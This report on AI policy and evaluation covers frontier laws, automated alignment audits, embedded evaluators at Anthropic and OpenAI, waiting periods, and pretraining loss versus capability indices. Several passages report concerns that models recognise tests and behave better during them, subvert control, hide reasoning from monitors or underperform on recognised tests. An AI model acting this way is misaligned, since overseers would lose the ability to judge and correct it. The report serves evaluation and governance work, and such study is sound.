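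SB 53 leaves more to the developer. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified", but the law sets no figure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model pretrained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would become a frontier model once later training exceeded 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many leading models may fall outside the law, because most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted by 机器之心. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining could miss progress made in other ways.

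Rules based on capability fit the problem better than rules based on computation, but they are partly circular, because a developer has to test an update to find out whether it changed the model enough to need testing. Quick screening tests can solve this for known dangers, such as skill at hacking. They would not have caught the GPT-4o update, which made the model more sycophantic but not more dangerous in the ways these rules cover.

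### Safety margins

If a model scores far enough below a dangerous level to leave room for later gains, a developer can apply the result to the next few updates instead of repeating every test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and set the warning level low enough to leave room for a sixfold increase. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

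How long a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress:

time before retesting = (dangerous level − tested score) / gain per month

机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 on the company's internal benchmark index in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. At that average rate of 3.5 points a month, a margin of 7 points would last two months. But scores rose 6 points in the first month alone, which would have used up most of the margin. The public would also have seen the danger late, because Anthropic's best released model in November scored only 179.4.

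A margin based on a general index is crude, since one dangerous skill can improve faster than the average. Margins also work only for abilities that tend to grow with further training. Nothing suggests that honesty or sycophancy changes at a steady rate, so a good result on one version does not show how close the model is to a bad result on the next. The finding that METR reviewed was safer because it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and required no prediction about stronger ones.

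### Automated audits

Developers can also make the tests faster. In an automated audit, one AI model puts the tested model through many invented situations, and a grader scores how the tested model behaves. A developer can run the same audit on every version and compare the results directly.

机器之心 reports Anthropic's misalignment scores for four models that entered post-training in the same period. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan argues from these figures that larger and more capable base models learn more from alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested. It may have scored better on misalignment only because it behaves better during tests.

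The main weakness of automated audits for frequent updates is that a model's score can improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same, if it recognises tests more often than the previous version did. Developers may also choose among candidate versions by their audit scores, and after many rounds they could select a model that does well on the audit without behaving better in real use. An audit also covers only the situations that someone thought to include. One could have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy with little effort, but only if its designers had already been looking for it.

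### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers can avoid starting again with every release if they follow a company continuously. METR (2025) planned to periodically assess the overall risk from each company, rather than assess one model at a time. Evaluators who work this way can study the training process and the monitoring systems, which change less often than the models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company says evaluators need to be experts in how tests can go wrong and to be independent, which rules out owning Anthropic shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, but that Anthropic can require some sensitive findings to be redacted.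 Such redactions removed much of the key evidence from METR's published assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which requests OpenAI refused, and an unredacted version of the report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

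Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but that the terms don't fulfil Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

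Even with these limits, the access suits frequent updates better than a test before release does. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read the model's attempts at tasks and study monitoring records to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting control, and whether they did so in tests or internal use. If either group finds a flaw in the training process, OpenAI can correct it for every later model that would have shared it.

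Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access to models, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are particularly useful when models are updated every few weeks, because without them nobody can tell whether a different result comes from the new model or from a change in the test.

### Reviews and waiting periods before internal use

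The last group of replies covers what a company does with a model before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company supports these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A review before staff use catches problems earlier than a release test can, but OpenAI is judging its own model while under pressure to give its researchers access. Transluce has access to safety case documents, which gives outsiders a partial check.

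Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the wait experimental and a small first step, and has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days is enough to repeat automated tests and look into surprising results, but less than METR had for o3. Sixty days would be long enough for Transluce's six-week assessment but not for Apollo's four months.

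A waiting period delays each model but doesn't necessarily make new models less frequent. Suppose a company finishes a better model every 30 days and must wait 60 days before using each one for research. Its researchers still get a new model every 30 days, but each is 60 days old when they get it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because research continued with the best model already in use, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that measures to slow development might gain a year or two. The estimate depends on an uncertain forecast, and it measures the delay rather than what testers could find during the wait, so it is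 stronger evidence against using a waiting period to slow development than against using one for testing.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal. A developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights, and could use the checkpoint only for safety testing during a waiting period. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems with long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

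The hash would prove that the model in use is the one the company tested. It can't show how similar two checkpoints are, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. Under a strict version of the rule, even a tiny repair would start a new waiting period, so the proposal lets the auditor approve a named checkpoint before the period ends if there is an emergency.

The proposal's rule would cover a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints became substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company could not avoid the rule by dividing a large improvement into many small updates, because each update would be compared with that same earlier model. But someone would still have to define "substantially", and the developer would make the first judgement and be penalised if it later proved wrong.

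## Measuring capability progress when much of the gain comes after pretraining

To decide whether a new model is "substantially" more capable than an old one, a developer or regulator needs a scale that applies to both. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about which scale to use. Pachocki proposed pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a base model predicts the next token of unseen text, on average. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning and has other drawbacks as a limit.

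Both want a scale for "pacing", or slowing development until safety work catches up. Kaplan replied four days after Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心.

### The case for pretraining loss

Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of text. If he is right, the predictor's loss should track progress in AI generally. He published the losses of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

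Loss also puts broad ability into one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. A drop in loss can be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure loss before they start reinforcement learning, which may bring its own risks.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own code, which outsiders have never seen and the models should not have memorised. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, one of them calls this code their best held-out test. The staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

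overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so at that point the model's predictions would be as uncertain as an even choice between two tokens.

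Nobody knows in advance what a model will be able to do at a given loss, so a limit at 0.70 would be a guess about where the danger begins. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative is to combine many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI based the first version of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on nearly 40 of them. The index gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

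expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 140 should score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 about 88%. Models at 170 and 180 would both score above 98%, so their scores on this benchmark would hardly differ. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores it has collected. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so the index can be used to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

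The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but 150 isn't "15% better" than 130. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete.

A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and that score can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data about other models. A specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field.

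Anthropic adapted the method for an internal index, AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organisation, AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two indices aren't directly comparable. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 on ECI and 169.9 on AECI.

### Same loss, different ability

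机器之心 reports the losses and AECI scores from Kaplan's article. The table shows a selection for OpenAI's models, with losses measured on OpenAI's code.

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not known to Anthropic |

Anthropic measured its own models on different data:

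| Anthropic model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best released model) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
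| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses can't be compared between the two tables, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.279 doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well as GPT-4o. The AECI scores are on one scale, but Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration, so the scores may understate the capability of OpenAI's models.

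Kaplan's main objection is that loss can't measure the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI score rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no change in loss.

The public index shows the same pattern over a longer period. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3.

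Pachocki would not dispute most of this. He notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity. He also proposed using loss alongside other measurements. Lower loss still goes with higher ability over the full range of both tables. The disagreement is about whether loss is reliable enough to be the main basis for a limit.

### What a limit on loss would encourage

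A limit would give developers a reason to report a high loss, and Kaplan argues that they could easily do so. They could change how the learning rate decays at the end of pretraining, add another training objective, or use a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train on ordinary next-token loss. They could also let the format of the test data differ from that of the training data. None of these has to make the finished assistant worse. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that small models did better after fine-tuning when their learning rate had never decayed, so skipping the decay might even make the assistant better.

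Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect capability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it could be as capable as any other model.

A low ECI score is harder to fake. Customers pay for the abilities that the index measures, so to fake one, a developer would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. This protection depends on models performing as well in tests as in real use, because a model that recognised tests could do worse on them without its developer losing customers.

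Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining loss could push laboratories towards riskier training. They could apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller base model, or move some next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't cover it. Tian and colleagues' *Reinforcement Mid-Training* adds the next-token and reinforcement learning losses, which shows how easily a developer could mix the two kinds of training.

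He argues that this would be worse for safety, citing Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models. Misalignment scores fell as the base models grew larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. By contrast, he thinks intense reinforcement learning magnifies any flaw in the rewards and makes models seek high scores for their own sake.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Four models from one company are a small sample, and the comparison varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. Testing Kaplan's claim would require comparing two equally capable models, one with a strong base and light reinforcement learning and the other with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning.

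The opposite risk is that a stronger base model can do more reasoning without writing it down, leaving less for monitors to read. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts these findings but expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. On balance, he thinks limiting only pretraining is the greater danger.

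He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three kinds of measurement: ability after post-training, using an index such as ECI; the model's skill at evading monitoring; and how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved humans remain.

### OpenAI's falling loss in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an acceleration of between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

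If the faster rate continued from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, in about two and a half months. At the earlier rate it would take almost a year and a half.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the change of slope mostly shows OpenAI catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in about March 2026, came a model codenamed Spud, which its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, enough time for another large training run of three or four months. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research to computing power it already had. Such a backlog can produce a steep fall only once. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but says METR should have included this explanation.

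Anthropic's losses give gw some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that these losses also fell faster in 2026. The and change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's losses had been fairly flat before. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell by about 0.043 a year up to the unreleased November model. The acceleration is smaller if the comparison ends with Fable 5.2, so part of it depends on models that outsiders can't test.

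Part of the change in OpenAI's slope could also be an artefact of how it measured loss. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measures loss on code. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Ivanov's results for open models changed little whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material.

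OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token would equal about 0.859 per old token, which is well below GPT-4's 0.91 instead of almost the same. Such a correction would make the decline before 2026 steeper and the acceleration smaller. The fall in 2026 would remain unless OpenAI changed tokeniser again.

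Despite the steep fall in loss, neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change of slope in early 2026. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that a model's benchmark results depend on both the quality of its base, which loss measures, and how well it uses a long series of output tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of output tokens until 2025 and more in base quality afterwards, with roughly the same total effect on the indices. METR presents this as a possible explanation and gives such notes less review than its reports.

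OpenAI's AECI scores fit that suggestion. They rose by about 24 points a year from GPT-4o (May 2024) to o3 (April 2025), while the loss stayed almost flat. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), the loss fell by 0.141, but the scores rose by only about 17 points a year.

### Progress at a fixed loss

If ability can rise while loss stays the same, a limit on loss would slow progress but not stop it. Ivanov estimated by how much, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, in a unit that doesn't depend on the tokeniser. He then fitted an equation of the form

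ECI = constant − b × loss + c × release date in years

The coefficient c is the yearly gain in score among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores.

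Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if his result applies to the leading closed models, but he isn't sure that it does. His data come from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining, and under a limit they would put more people and chips into post-training. The estimate also assumes that nobody inflates the reported loss.

Developers of open models can also distil from stronger closed models, whose abilities come partly from better pretraining. A limit on every laboratory would hold back those closed models too, so progress at a fixed loss might slow. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open models train more aggressively for benchmarks, so the yearly 6.9 points could partly overstate progress.

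Closed models gained much faster at a fixed loss when developers first added reasoning training. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models rose from 128.8 to 147.1 between GPT-4o and o3, or about 20 points a year. Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 141.8 between versions 3.5 and 3.7, or about 17 points a year. These periods were exceptional because the starting models had no reasoning training, whereas all of Ivanov's models already had it.

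### The changes of slope in 2024 and 2025

Reasoning training also coincided with a lasting change in the ECI trend. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also notes that growth in METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024. In a separate analysis, the best reasoning models gained 14 ECI points a year from September 2024, while the best models without reasoning gained 6.

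Epoch AI warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are very uncertain, and the slope before the break depends partly on those estimates. The agreement between ECI and the time horizon is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on tasks that people chose with current models in mind. A shift in what researchers decided to test could therefore affect both.

Anthropic's progress sped up later, and researchers disagree about why. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of progress and then set the pace for the industry, while Anthropic's did not do the same until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have the same cause, large-scale reasoning training, a year later. METR had guessed in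 its assessment of Anthropic that help from AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Epoch AI's scores broadly match this timing:

| Developer | From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

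But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points more than the version from four months earlier, with the same pretraining loss. Anthropic was therefore already getting large gains from post-training well before its slope changed. nostalgebraist's explanation could still hold if Anthropic greatly expanded its reinforcement learning later in 2025, but it can't fully explain the change, because Anthropic's loss also fell from 0.279 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 by spring 2026.

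The later data also fit more than one trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of AECI scores and suggested that there was a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. dprkay had expected a substantial jump and some help from AI, and the data are consistent with both.

Forecasts depend on what is causing the faster progress. A one-off speed-up from reasoning training should level off, but if AI is doing more of the research, each better model can speed up work on the next.

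### Training for the test

An index made from benchmarks can rise because developers have trained their models for the kinds of tasks in the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which a developer trains on the test questions and so leaks the answers. For example, a developer might add many school mathematics problems to mid-training, knowing that laboratories compare models on such problems. This is legitimate, but it makes benchmark scores harder to compare.

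The paper's correction is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%, but both score 60% after identical fine-tuning. The newer model's lead came from better preparation for the task, and the two had the same potential on it. If a gap remained, it would be better evidence of a difference in underlying ability. The paper found that differences in preparation could explain why one family of models seemed superior to another. It also found that abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly at a certain model size appeared more gradually once models had trained on the task.

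The correction is difficult to apply to the leading models of 2026, because outsiders can't freely retrain closed models and a short round of fine-tuning can't equalise models that differ by months of reinforcement learning in thousands of environments. The correction also measures something different from ECI. Testing models after equal preparation shows what they could learn to do, while an ordinary benchmark shows what the released version does for its users. The uncorrected score is usually the better guide to how useful or dangerous a product is today.

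Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overrates models whose developers optimise for the benchmarks in it. To limit selective reporting, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. This doesn't correct for training aimed at the tasks themselves. A held-out loss is less vulnerable to such training. OpenAI's private code is particularly hard for other developers to target, but because it is private, no one else can repeat the measurement.

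### Early estimates of post-training gains

Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and colleagues tried to measure gains from post-training on the same scale as gains from pretraining. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and choosing the best of several answers. They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

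Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates came from published results, not new experiments, and each applied to particular benchmarks.

The cost estimate is out of date for leading models, whose developers now spend a much larger share of their compute on post-training. It still holds for small updates that reuse an existing recipe.

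The gains estimated in the 2023 paper now look modest. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's convention was that each whole version number meant a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about tenfold. That step raised the ECI score by 11.4 points. The score rose 18.3 points from GPT-4o to o3, at nearly the same loss. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 11.4 points, o3's gain is equivalent to about a fortyfold increase. This calculation is very rough. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods, so extra compute alone probably added less than 11.4 points, which would make the compute equivalent of o3's gain larger. In addition, o3 combines several techniques and uses more computation for each answer, while the 2023 paper estimated techniques one at a time.

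### Why compute thresholds track capability poorly

Many rules for advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. Epoch AI thinks this was reasonable when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute and more pretraining reliably gave a better model. Caputo warned in early 2025 that this assumption was weakening. Distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training can all use substantial compute and add capability, but regulators often don't count them. A small model distilled from a large one uses little training compute of its own, even though its abilities depend on the large model's training.

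Better methods weaken the connection further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, a 2025 developer needed about 1/44 of the compute that a 2019 developer needed for the same result. Part of the gain from data may come from familiarity with the test format, since most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and newer datasets may contain more text of that kind.

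By 2026, the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's and New York's laws no longer reliably identified the leading models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year used less compute than that. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even if nothing restricted its research. The developer would still need a lot of compute, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

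A limit on loss would reflect efficiency gains in pretraining that a compute threshold misses. But it would not distinguish GPT-4o from o3, and neither would any rule that counts only pretraining compute.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cover more current models, but better methods would make the new threshold less effective over time too. If efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.9 a year, the average rate in Patel and Han's small experiments, it will improve tenfold in less than four years, which would cancel out the whole reduction.
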